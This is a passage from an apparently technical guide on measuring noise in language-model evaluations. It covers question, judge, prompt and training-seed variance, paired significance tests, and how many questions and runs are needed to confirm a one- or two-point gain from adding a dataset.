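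*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general pattern with a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over five runs, it reports standard deviations of 2.00 points on GPQA, 0.66 on IFEval and 0.14 on MMLU-Pro.

Repeating a test can take a lot of computing. While Ettinger and colleagues were developing their recipe, evaluation used between 10% and 20% of their computing budget. LiveCodeBench was noisy but had few prompts, so it was practical to sample ten answers for each. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this was enough to make the scores stable. The textbook also reports that scores can change with the number of prompts a computer processes together and the way it divides the model between chips.

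All of these runs used the same questions each time, so they measure prediction noise but not data noise, which can be large. At a score of 85%, IFEval's 541 prompts give a total standard error of about 1.5 points with one answer per prompt. The measured 0.88 points would account for only about a third of that variance. In the SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-Preview averaged 34.4% with the second kind of agent software, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, the total standard error is 2.1 points, so repeated runs capture about half the variance.

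Leaving out the error from the choice of questions is most misleading on tests with few questions and many answers to each, where a small spread between runs can make a score look more precise than it is. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores that average 32 answers to each of the 30 questions. Repeating the procedure with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. But if the model's chances of success on different questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of 30 questions alone would add a standard error of 5.3 points.

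Published error bars sometimes omit the noise from the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined the confidence intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

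Leaving out data noise is correct if only the fixed questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. NIST calls performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who wants a model that is better at mathematics, not just one that scores higher on 30 known problems, needs to measure generalized accuracy.

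For an ablation, repeated runs are less misleading than these examples suggest, because pairing may already have removed most of the data noise. A team can check this by saving several answers to each question from both models, estimating the prediction variance for each question, and averaging the estimates. This is far more precise than measuring the spread of a few overall scores. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five answers each, the estimate from overall scores has about 500 times the variance.

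With only K answers to each question, a model's measured success rates differ between questions partly by luck, and an uncorrected estimate of the data variance counts this luck as a difference in difficulty. Subtracting the prediction variance divided by K removes the error. Wang found that on MATH500, with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

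### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misinterprets the passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions. The correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

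SE_clustered = sqrt( SE² + (1/N²) × sum over pairs of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from one group, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

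Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, the correct standard error is three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. In Tülu 3, no group of training data changed the DROP score by more than 2.0 points. Changes this small are weaker evidence of a real effect than they would be if all 9,622 questions were independent.

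A paired comparison needs the same correction, applied to the differences between the two models' scores. Some of the grouping's effect may cancel, because a hard passage is hard for both models, but a new dataset could still help with some passages more than others. Wang's measurements do not include this correction. SWE-bench Verified could well need it, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, but 12 groups are too few for the formula to be reliable.

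### Prompt wording and AI judges

A score also depends on how the team words its prompts and, for open-ended answers, on which language model judges them. Another reasonable choice might have given a different score. Messing argues that standard errors usually ignore this variation, and that adding questions makes the mistake worse. In simplified form, with N questions, V prompt wordings and M judges:

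variance of the score = question variance / N + prompt variance / V + judge variance / M + smaller terms

If a team uses one prompt and one judge, adding questions doesn't change the second and third terms. The ordinary confidence interval keeps narrowing, but around a result that may be specific to that judge. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. With one AI judge and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals were about right for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches they contained the average result across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

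In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The sources of error differed greatly between tests. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges over particular responses added 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt added less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

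MMLU needs no judge, and differences between questions were the largest source of variance there. Four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. However, Messing had excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. A prompt that breaks the answer format can therefore outweigh every other source of noise, even though small changes in wording may matter little.

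These figures describe the error in a score, which can have less effect on a comparison between two versions of a model. If one judge grades both versions with the same prompt, any general strictness or leniency affects both scores and cancels in the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used one fixed judge to look for unwanted changes after fine-tuning. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models being tested. When the judge regraded 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label.

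Kaplan also tested whether the error estimates were realistic by comparing each model with itself. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a difference twice, which is the expected number. The questions came in groups of six paraphrases, and Kaplan treated each group as a single unit. A team can run the same check on its own suite before trusting a one-point gain.

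Kaplan and Messing reach very different figures for judges largely because they measure different things. Kaplan's judge was consistent with itself, but that doesn't show another judge would have agreed. Using the same judge for both versions of a model also doesn't cancel out the judge's bias if the new training data changes a trait that the bias affects. For example, a dataset that makes answers longer could raise the score from a judge biased towards long answers and lower it from one biased towards short ones. Messing's calculations do not separate out this interaction between model and judge. A team that sees a gain on AlpacaEval after adding chat data should therefore have a second judge grade the same answers from both versions.

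## Noise from the training run

Training the same model twice on the same data with the same settings produces two different models, and their scores can differ by several points. This variation is called seed noise. More questions, more answers per question and better judges make each model's score more precise, but they don't show what a third run would have scored.

### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In supervised fine-tuning, it mainly determines the order of the training examples. Each update starts from the weights left by earlier ones, so two runs that use the same examples in different orders end up with different weights. Many teams use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The seed can also set the random starting values of some of these matrices. In reinforcement learning, the seed also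 affects which attempts the model samples, and therefore which earn a reward.

Someone choosing between two released models can ignore noise from the training run. Both models are already trained, so only noise from the questions and the sampled answers matters. Training noise does matter for a claim that a dataset improves mathematics, because the claim is about what will happen when someone trains on that dataset again. One run with the dataset and one without it provide only one sample of each condition.

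For R training runs, N questions and K answers to each question, the variance of a recipe's average score is roughly:

variance = seed variance / R + data variance / N + prediction variance / (R × N × K)

Only more training runs reduce the first term. A comparison of two recipes includes seed noise from both, so the factor of √2 for the difference between two single runs applies here too.

### Tülu 3's seeds

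Lambert and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning on their final mixture with five seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model and three for the 70-billion-parameter model. These are the suite averages:

| Seed | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| 789 | 59.8 | – |
| 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Mean | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.33 |

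The three 70B scores lie 0.33, −1.47 and 1.13 points from their mean, and the squares of these deviations add up to 3.55. With so few runs, the usual estimate of the standard deviation divides this sum by the number of runs minus one, which gives 1.77, and takes the square root, which is 1.33 points. Seed 123 gave the best 8B model and the worst 70B model, so there is no point in searching for a good seed to reuse.

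At 8B, removing one group of data from the mixture lowered the suite average by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Two 8B runs that differ only in seed would typically be about 0.2 points apart, so seed noise is very unlikely to explain those drops. Comparing against the complete mixture's mean instead of its best run shrinks each drop by only 0.2 points. At 70B, two such runs would typically be 1.9 points apart, so an experiment with one run per mixture could easily have missed the same effects or reversed them.

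This comparison applies only to the suite average. Individual benchmarks may vary more from seed to seed, with their rises and falls cancelling out in the average, so we can't use the small 8B figure to judge whether a one-point fall on BBH is real.

Three runs are also too few to estimate spread well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 0.7 to 8.4 points for the 70B model and 0.08 to 0.37 points for the 8B model, which had five runs. The intervals don't overlap, so the larger model probably did vary more, but its true spread could be half the estimate or six times as large. The comparison covers only two model sizes, trained at different learning rates, so it doesn't show that large models are noisier in general.

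### Three identical runs in Greek

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) got a much larger spread when they trained models to reason in Greek. Their main model, from the Qwen family, has 36 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token. They trained it with LoRA on about 59,000 Greek questions with worked reasoning, and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic.

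For several weeks, the accuracy score would not improve. The researchers blamed their training data and built five more collections to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration with nothing changed except the seed:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. All three models answered the same questions and always output the most probable next token, so the gap comes from training. That gap was larger than every data effect the researchers had been interpreting, and they withdrew or corrected several conclusions they had written. In one comparison, they had expected 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning to beat a random selection of the same size by more than two points,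 but the difference was 0.5 points.

Two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. Most of the drop came from logic, where the first two seeds differ by 20.6 points. If the average gives the three subjects equal weight, as it appears to, that gap accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between their averages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut a model's accuracy on true statements in the logic test from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect its results on the other statements. The model had begun to answer "unknown" where it used to answer "true". This change in its default answer is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

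Three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Some behaviour hardly depended on the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, whereas the original model had not done so on any of the 1,000 questions. Shares this close to 100% have little room to vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. The typical length ranged from 132 to 152 words across the seeds, compared with 1,010 for the original model. A few runs are enough to establish a reduction of more than 800 words when the seeds differ by only 20.

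But behaviour isn't always more stable than accuracy. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, so a team that measured it once before and once after adding a dataset could have concluded that the dataset raised it, lowered it or had no effect.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of training runs per recipe:

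n ≥ 2 × [ (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ ]²

σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives the experiment a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The factor of 2 is there because both recipes have seed noise.

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the researchers would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points. They would need about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs required. They lacked the resources for either experiment.

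By the same formula, one run per recipe should be enough to detect a one-point change in the suite average of the 8B Tülu 3 model, provided the estimate of σ is about right. The change is much larger than the seed noise at that size. Detecting the same change in the 70B model would take 38 runs per recipe. Lambert and colleagues trained each 70B model on 64 GPUs for 50 hours, so comparing two recipes would take about 240,000 GPU-hours.

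These answers depend on how accurate the estimate of σ is. The 95% interval for the Greek study's standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect might take anywhere from 3 to 400 runs per recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also warn that they measured the spread in only one configuration of one model and are assuming it applies to their other models.

One of their accuracy effects, the 6.3-point difference between a model trained only on reasoning examples and one trained further on a mixture with about 59,000 ordinary instruction examples, held up across more runs. Those two runs alone could not establish the effect, because two identical runs would typically differ by 6.2 points. But over the whole project, the researchers had trained six models the first way, which averaged 73.6, and nine the second way, which averaged 66.7. With a standard deviation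 of 4.4 points, the 6.9-point gap between these averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is about three standard errors from zero.

The researchers tested the gap by reshuffling the labels on the 15 models in every possible way. A gap as large as the real one appeared in only about 8 of every 10,000 arrangements. However, the models also differed in which version of the training data they used. When the researchers compared models only within the same version, the real arrangement ranked second of 16, and 16 arrangements are too few to settle the matter. For a model from another family, with one run per recipe, the difference went the other way. The result is therefore good evidence about one model but doesn't establish a general rule.

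### Why averaging over benchmarks may not help

Prediction noise largely cancels in a suite average because chance errors on GSM8K are independent of chance errors on MMLU. Seed noise can shift many scores together because every benchmark tests the same weights. If a training run happens to produce a model that often omits the final answer line or refuses too much, the model can lose points on every benchmark whose grading depends on that behaviour.

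Suppose each of B benchmarks has a seed standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Then:

variance of the suite average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

If each benchmark score has a standard deviation of one point and the scores vary independently, the average of twelve has a standard deviation of 0.29 points. If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.74 points, and even averaging a hundred benchmarks would only reduce it to 0.71.

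The 70B Tülu 3 runs suggest that scores sometimes do move together. The best and worst runs differ by 2.6 points on the suite average, or 31 points across the twelve benchmarks. If the benchmarks varied independently and equally, each would need a standard deviation of 4.6 points to produce that spread, which seems like a lot for a model of this size. Several scores probably fell together, although one very bad result, like the logic score in the Greek study, could have a similar effect. The published seed results include only the suite averages, so it isn't possible to tell which happened.

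Repeated runs of a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, look more reassuring. In *CLIVO*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing a data mixture. They drew 100,000 examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times for each mixture. The standard deviation was 0.13 points for the overall score, 0.53 for general visual questions, 0.59 for reading documents and charts, and 0.11 for knowledge.

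The method builds a separate mixture for each target, so the overall score and the category scores come from different sets of models. These four figures therefore don't establish that noise averages out, although they seem to show it.

The baseline that selected examples at random gives a fairer comparison, since the same three models took all seven tests:

| Score | Standard deviation across three runs |
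|---|---|
| General visual questions | 0.28 |
| Documents and charts | 0.09 |
| Knowledge | 0.44 |
| Overall | 0.23 |

The overall score again varied less than two of the three categories. Its standard deviation would have been about 0.18 if the categories had varied independently and 0.27 if they had been perfectly correlated. So some of the noise cancelled, but probably less than it would have with independent benchmarks, though three runs give only a rough indication. A team can't assume that its own suite will behave like this one rather than like the 70B Tülu 3 runs.

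### Keeping the best run

Lambert and colleagues released the best run at each size. They had also tried averaging the weights of models trained with different seeds, which gave 60.2 at 8B and 72.5 at 70B, about the same as the best single runs.

The runs produce different models, so it makes sense to release the one that scored highest on the development suite. This is true even though part of its lead may disappear on new questions, because choosing the highest score also favours a model that was lucky on that suite.

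However, the best score is too high as an estimate of the recipe's mean score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of five 1.16. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, keeping the best of three therefore adds about 1.1 points by luck. This closely matches the results for the 70B Tülu 3 model, whose best run scored 72.6 and whose mean was 71.5.

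Suppose a team trains its new recipe three times, keeps the best run, and compares it with a single run of the old recipe. On average, it will report a gain of about a point even if the new dataset has no effect. Giving both recipes three runs removes this bias only if their scores vary equally. If the standard deviation is 1.3 points for the new recipe and 0.3 for the old one, comparing the best of three runs still favours the new recipe by more than 0.8 points on average.

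Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. A team might rerun training only when a score looks disappointing, assuming that something must have gone wrong. If it reruns whenever the first score is below the recipe's true mean, and then reports the second, the reported score will exceed the true mean by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, or about half a point when the standard deviation is 1.3. Reporting the mean of all completed runs avoids both problems. A team that wants to exclude failed runs needs to define failure before it sees the benchmark scores.

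### Which stage to repeat

Training has several stages, and repeating one of them measures only the noise from that stage. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) compares two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model. Late in pretraining, one version saw its data in random order, while the other saw lower-rated material first and higher-rated material last. The second version's final weights are an average of several late checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

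The team then gave both versions the same supervised fine-tuning three times, with a new data order each time but always the same order for both. The table shows the second version's lead on GSM8K, in points:

| Fine-tuning data | First order | Second order | Third order | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grade-school mathematics | +1.82 | +2.12 | +1.36 | +1.77 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics and code | +3.26 | +1.21 | +1.59 | +2.02 | 0.63 |

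Training both versions on examples in the same order can cancel some of the seed noise, because an order that suits one may also suit the other. This seems to have worked on the mathematics data, where treating the runs as unmatched would raise the standard error from 0.22 to 0.61. On the mathematics and code data, matching made almost no difference. Matching is worth doing because it takes no extra compute, but a team can't count on it to replace extra runs. It is harder in an experiment that adds a dataset, since the new examples change the order of everything else.

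The second version does better in all six comparisons, which is fairly good evidence that this particular pretrained model does better on GSM8K after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the second version's ordering of pretraining data is better, because the comparison includes only one pretrained model per ordering. Another pretraining run could have shifted all six results in the same direction.

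The Greek study has a similar limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied reinforcement learning to one of their fine-tuned models, and the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%. A control run with random rewards ended at 22.1%. Both runs started from the same model, so seed noise in the fine-tuning can't explain the difference. But another fine-tuning seed could have produced a model with few such errors to fix. The team ran each version of the reinforcement learning once and treated an accompanying accuracy gain of about 3.5 points as possible noise.

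### Estimating noise from neighbouring checkpoints

Training a model many times to measure noise is often too expensive, but a single run usually leaves several checkpoints that a team can test. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose using the variation between the last few checkpoints as a substitute for seed noise.

To test whether the spread in scores between a run's final checkpoints tracks the spread between runs, they pretrained a model with about a billion parameters ten times with different initial weights and ten times with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

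The broader aim of Heineman and colleagues is to find benchmarks that help developers make decisions from small experiments. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models, and its noise as the standard deviation across final checkpoints. They divide both by the average score so that different scales are comparable. A benchmark is useful when the ratio of signal to noise is high:

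signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / [standard deviation across final checkpoints / mean score]

The two means come from different sets of models, so they don't cancel exactly.

To test the signal-to-noise ratio, the team used small models trained on 25 pretraining datasets to predict which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Signal alone and noise alone poorly indicated which benchmarks predicted well, but the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in prediction accuracy between benchmarks. Averaging each model's score over several late checkpoints also improved predictions. For the average of 30 benchmarks, scored by the probability the model gave to the correct answers, it raised prediction accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%.

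This correlation is more useful for choosing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular post-training gain is real. A strong correlation means the same benchmarks tend to be noisy across both checkpoints and seeds, but the two kinds of noise can differ in size, so a checkpoint spread of half a point does not imply a seed spread of half a point.

Checkpoints from one run also share everything that happened earlier in that run. If a run goes wrong as seed 43 did in the Greek study, its last checkpoints will probably all score close to 69, and the small spread between them will make a bad estimate look precise. Similarly, in Wang's comparison of two models on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five checkpoints made the difference between the two runs much clearer but could not show whether a second run of the better recipe would win again.

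Heineman and colleagues studied only pretraining, and they note that averaging checkpoints reduces just one of many sources of noise. Averaging may work less well in post-training. Fine-tuning runs are short, and developers commonly lower the learning rate towards zero at the end, so the last few checkpoints can be nearly identical.

The method works best for rejecting weak claims. If a gain is no larger than the usual variation between neighbouring checkpoints, a team can dismiss it without another training run. A larger gain still needs repeated training runs before it counts as evidence that the dataset helped.

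## How to test a claimed gain of one or two points

Suppose a team adds a mathematics dataset to its post-training recipe, retrains the model, and sees its MATH score rise from 88.0 to 89.2. The claims the team can make about this gain depend partly on choices it should make before running the test.

### Stating the claim

"The dataset adds 1.2 points on MATH" can be a claim about one trained model or about the training recipe. Only a claim about the recipe has to allow for seed noise, and a paper makes that kind of claim when it recommends the dataset to other developers.

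The team then fixes the target benchmark, the non-target benchmarks, the prompts, the grading rules and the number of answers per question, all of which must be identical for both models. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned comparison that broke this rule. The tasks had the same names in both conditions, but one condition altered the code repository before the agent saw it, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid.

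The team also writes down the smallest gain that would change its decision. Jarmak recommends doing this before seeing any results, so that the team can't redefine success to fit the observed gain. The team sets this minimum at one point. It also decides to accept no loss larger than one point on any non-target benchmark.

### How many questions the test needs

In a paired comparison, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. Let d be the share of such questions, δ the true gain, and N the total number of questions. The difference in score on a single question has variance d − δ², which is close to d when the gain is small. The standard error of the measured gain is therefore about sqrt(d/N).

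A test at the 5% level counts a gain as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain is exactly that large, chance will push the measured gain below the threshold half the time. Statisticians usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, which they call 80% power. The true gain must then lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed result falls that far below its mean only 20% of the time:

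δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × sqrt(d/N)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the number of questions:

N = 7.84 × d/δ²

If the models disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a one-point gain takes about 7,800 questions and detecting a two-point gain takes about 2,000. Turned around, the same formula gives the smallest gain that each benchmark can detect with 80% power:

| Benchmark | Questions | 4% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
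|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.4 points | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.4 points | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

At 10% disagreement, even MATH is slightly too small for our team's purpose, because a true one-point gain would pass the test only about 61% of the time.

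These figures are not significance thresholds, a distinction that *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes. The paper also shows why how often the compared models disagree matters as much as the number of questions. In its experiments, a 3.0-point gain from one technique was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another on a test of the same size, because the models in the first comparison disagreed less often.

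The top models on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions, give a more extreme example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions it would take to tell each pair of neighbouring models apart, allowing for questions that share a subject. The top two models differ by 1.18 points but agree so often that about 2,300 questions are enough. The fifth and sixth differ by 1.88 points, but telling them apart would take about 39,000 questions.

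A team can estimate d from earlier pairs of its own models by adding forgetting and backward transfer, both measured without correcting for guessing. A team without such data can use Wang's rule for paired noise, which implies that d is roughly p(1 − p) for two models that score about p and answer each question once. That gives 10% at a score of 89%, as in our example, but 24% at a score of 60%, where detecting a one-point gain would take almost 19,000 questions.

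Sampling more answers is often easier than finding more questions. With several answers per question, the team replaces d in the formula with the variance of the difference between the two models' average scores on a question. Wang's measurements on MATH500 imply that data noise there is typically at most a fifth of the total variance. Four answers per question would then cut the variance to at most 40% of its original value, so the team would need about 3,100 questions instead of 7,800.

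A small subset of a benchmark can rarely support a claimed gain of one or two points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test in twelve languages, has one section with about 26 questions per language. With 25% disagreement and a stricter 1% significance level, two systems would have to differ by 34 points in one language before the test could reliably tell them apart. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems within a language.

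A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it detects. Suppose the true gain is one point and the standard error is also one point. The test will find a significant gain only about 17% of the time, and only when luck has added to the true gain. Those significant gains will average about 2.5 points.

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes that developers state the smallest difference a comparison can detect before they run it. The paper is about models compressed to use less memory, and it argues that comparisons with the uncompressed versions are routinely too small to detect the expected change. Ablations of training data have the same problem, since the expected change is often just as small.

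### McNemar's test

Our team runs both models on the 5,000 MATH problems and counts the four possible outcomes:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 4,180 | 220 |
| **Old model wrong** | 280 | 320 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 500 problems on which the models disagree. If neither model is better, each of these problems is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The new model should win about 250, with a standard deviation of 11. It won 280. If b is the number of problems that only the new model solved and c the number that only the old model solved, then:

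z = (b − c)/sqrt(b + c) = (280 − 220)/sqrt(500) = 2.68

The p-value is 0.007, which means a difference at least this large would occur 0.7% of the time if the models were equally good. The gain is therefore significant at the 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the team has good evidence of a gain but not of a gain of at least one point.

When the models disagree on only a few questions, the team should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using the normal approximation. The choice can matter even on a large test. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. Both are so close to 0.05 that the result is weak evidence under either version.

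McNemar's test requires one right-or-wrong answer per question. For partial credit, or for several answers averaged together, a paired bootstrap does the same job.

Kotawala also warns of a mistake that halves the estimate of how many questions are needed. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their results on individual questions correlate at 0.30. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes 1,028 questions. Someone who has only a calculator for unpaired comparisons might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to account for the pairing. If the calculator gives 736, the result is 515, about half the correct number.

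The shortcut fails because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between two scores contains noise from both. Some calculators include both variances and return 1,471 for the same example, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives 1,030. The error is therefore in how people combine the two steps. A team can enter this example into its own calculator to check which figure it returns, or avoid the problem by using the formula based on d.

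Published rankings often use too few questions to reliably detect the gaps they show. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five models on four tests from a public leaderboard, checking whether each test was large enough to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The test was too small for all seven gaps of two points or less, four of the ten gaps between two and five points, and none of the larger gaps. Two versions of one model would probably disagree less than these models did, so an ablation could detect somewhat smaller gaps with the same questions.

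### Adding seed noise

The result so far supports a claim about the model. For a claim about the recipe, the variance must also include seed noise from both recipes. With R training runs per recipe:

variance of the difference = 2 × (seed variance)/R + variance from questions and answers

Suppose we know from earlier work that the standard deviation between seeds on MATH is 0.5 points. The standard error from questions and answers is 0.45 points. With one run per recipe, the total standard error is sqrt(2 × 0.25 + 0.20), or 0.84 points. The 1.2-point gain is then 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.15.

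Even with unlimited questions, seed noise would leave a standard error of 0.71 points, so no gain below 1.4 points would be significant. With three runs per recipe, the total standard error falls to about 0.6, and an average gain of 1.2 points would just reach significance. If the team has to estimate the seed noise from those six runs alone, it should use a threshold of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, because an estimate from so few runs is often too low.

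Ignoring seed noise produces many false claims. With the figures above, McNemar's test on one run per recipe would show a significant difference about 30% of the time even if the dataset had no effect. In a 2018 study summarised by Jarmak, Reimers and Gurevych compared single runs of two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

Jarmak also gives a more recent example, in which two configurations of a coding agent were compared on five tasks. After one run each, one configuration led by 5.4 points, largely because of a 30-point lead on a single task. After three runs each, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.35 points, which was not significant, and the lead on that task had disappeared. The same thing can happen when a team retrains a model, although in this example only the agent was rerun.

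### The error of a suite average

If the team claims a gain in its suite average, it needs the standard error of that average. For K benchmarks with independent errors and equal weights:

SE of average = (1/K) × sqrt(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²)

For a suite of the four benchmarks above, with 10% disagreement on each, the calculation gives:

| Benchmark | Standard error of the difference | Share of the average's variance |
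|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.5 points | 67% |
| IFEval | 1.4 points | 20% |
| GSM8K | 1.0 points | 11% |
| MATH | 0.4 points | 2% |
| Average of the four | 0.76 points | 100% |

The average is more precise than three of its four parts because chance errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. A 1.5-point change in the average would be significant, but a change on HumanEval would have to reach 4.8 points. If twelve benchmarks each have a standard error of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.43. A one-point rise in that average is 2.3 standard errors from zero, while a two-point loss on one benchmark is only 1.3 and could easily be chance. A team can therefore be fairly sure that the average rose while knowing very little about which scores fell.

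Averaging can also hide a gain. Our team's 1.2-point gain on MATH is clear on that benchmark, but it raises the average of the four benchmarks by only 0.3 points, less than half a standard error.

The last column of the table shows where extra evaluation would make the average more precise. Doubling the number of MATH problems would hardly help, but sampling several answers to each HumanEval problem could help noticeably.

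The formula doesn't account for anything that shifts several scores together, such as seed noise or the problems that HumanEval and HumanEval+ share. If a suite includes both benchmarks, evaluators should average their scores into one before applying the formula. The simplest way to test a claim about the recipe is to calculate the suite average for each training run and measure how much those averages vary.

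### Many tests at once

With twelve independent tests at the 5% level and no true change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

Holm's correction, from 1979, brings that chance back down to 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10, and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, it stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant. Suppose these are the four smallest p-values in our team's suite:

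| Benchmark | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.0008 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | Yes |
| AlpacaEval | 0.0044 | 0.05/11 = 0.0045 | Yes |
| MATH | 0.0073 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | No |
| GSM8K | 0.0200 | Not compared | No |

The MATH gain is no longer significant. If the team had named MATH in advance as the one benchmark for its claim, it could have compared the same p-value with 0.05. This is a strong reason to write the claim down first, and using the 0.05 threshold is legitimate only if the team did so. The correction should also cover every dataset the team tried.

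The correction is meant to prevent false claims, but it also makes real losses harder to detect, which can make it easier to release a damaged model. With twelve comparisons, a loss large enough for an ordinary test to detect 80% of the time has only about a 47% chance of passing Holm's strictest threshold. Restoring 80% power would take about 1.75 times as many questions. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala puts the figure at up to 2.11 times.

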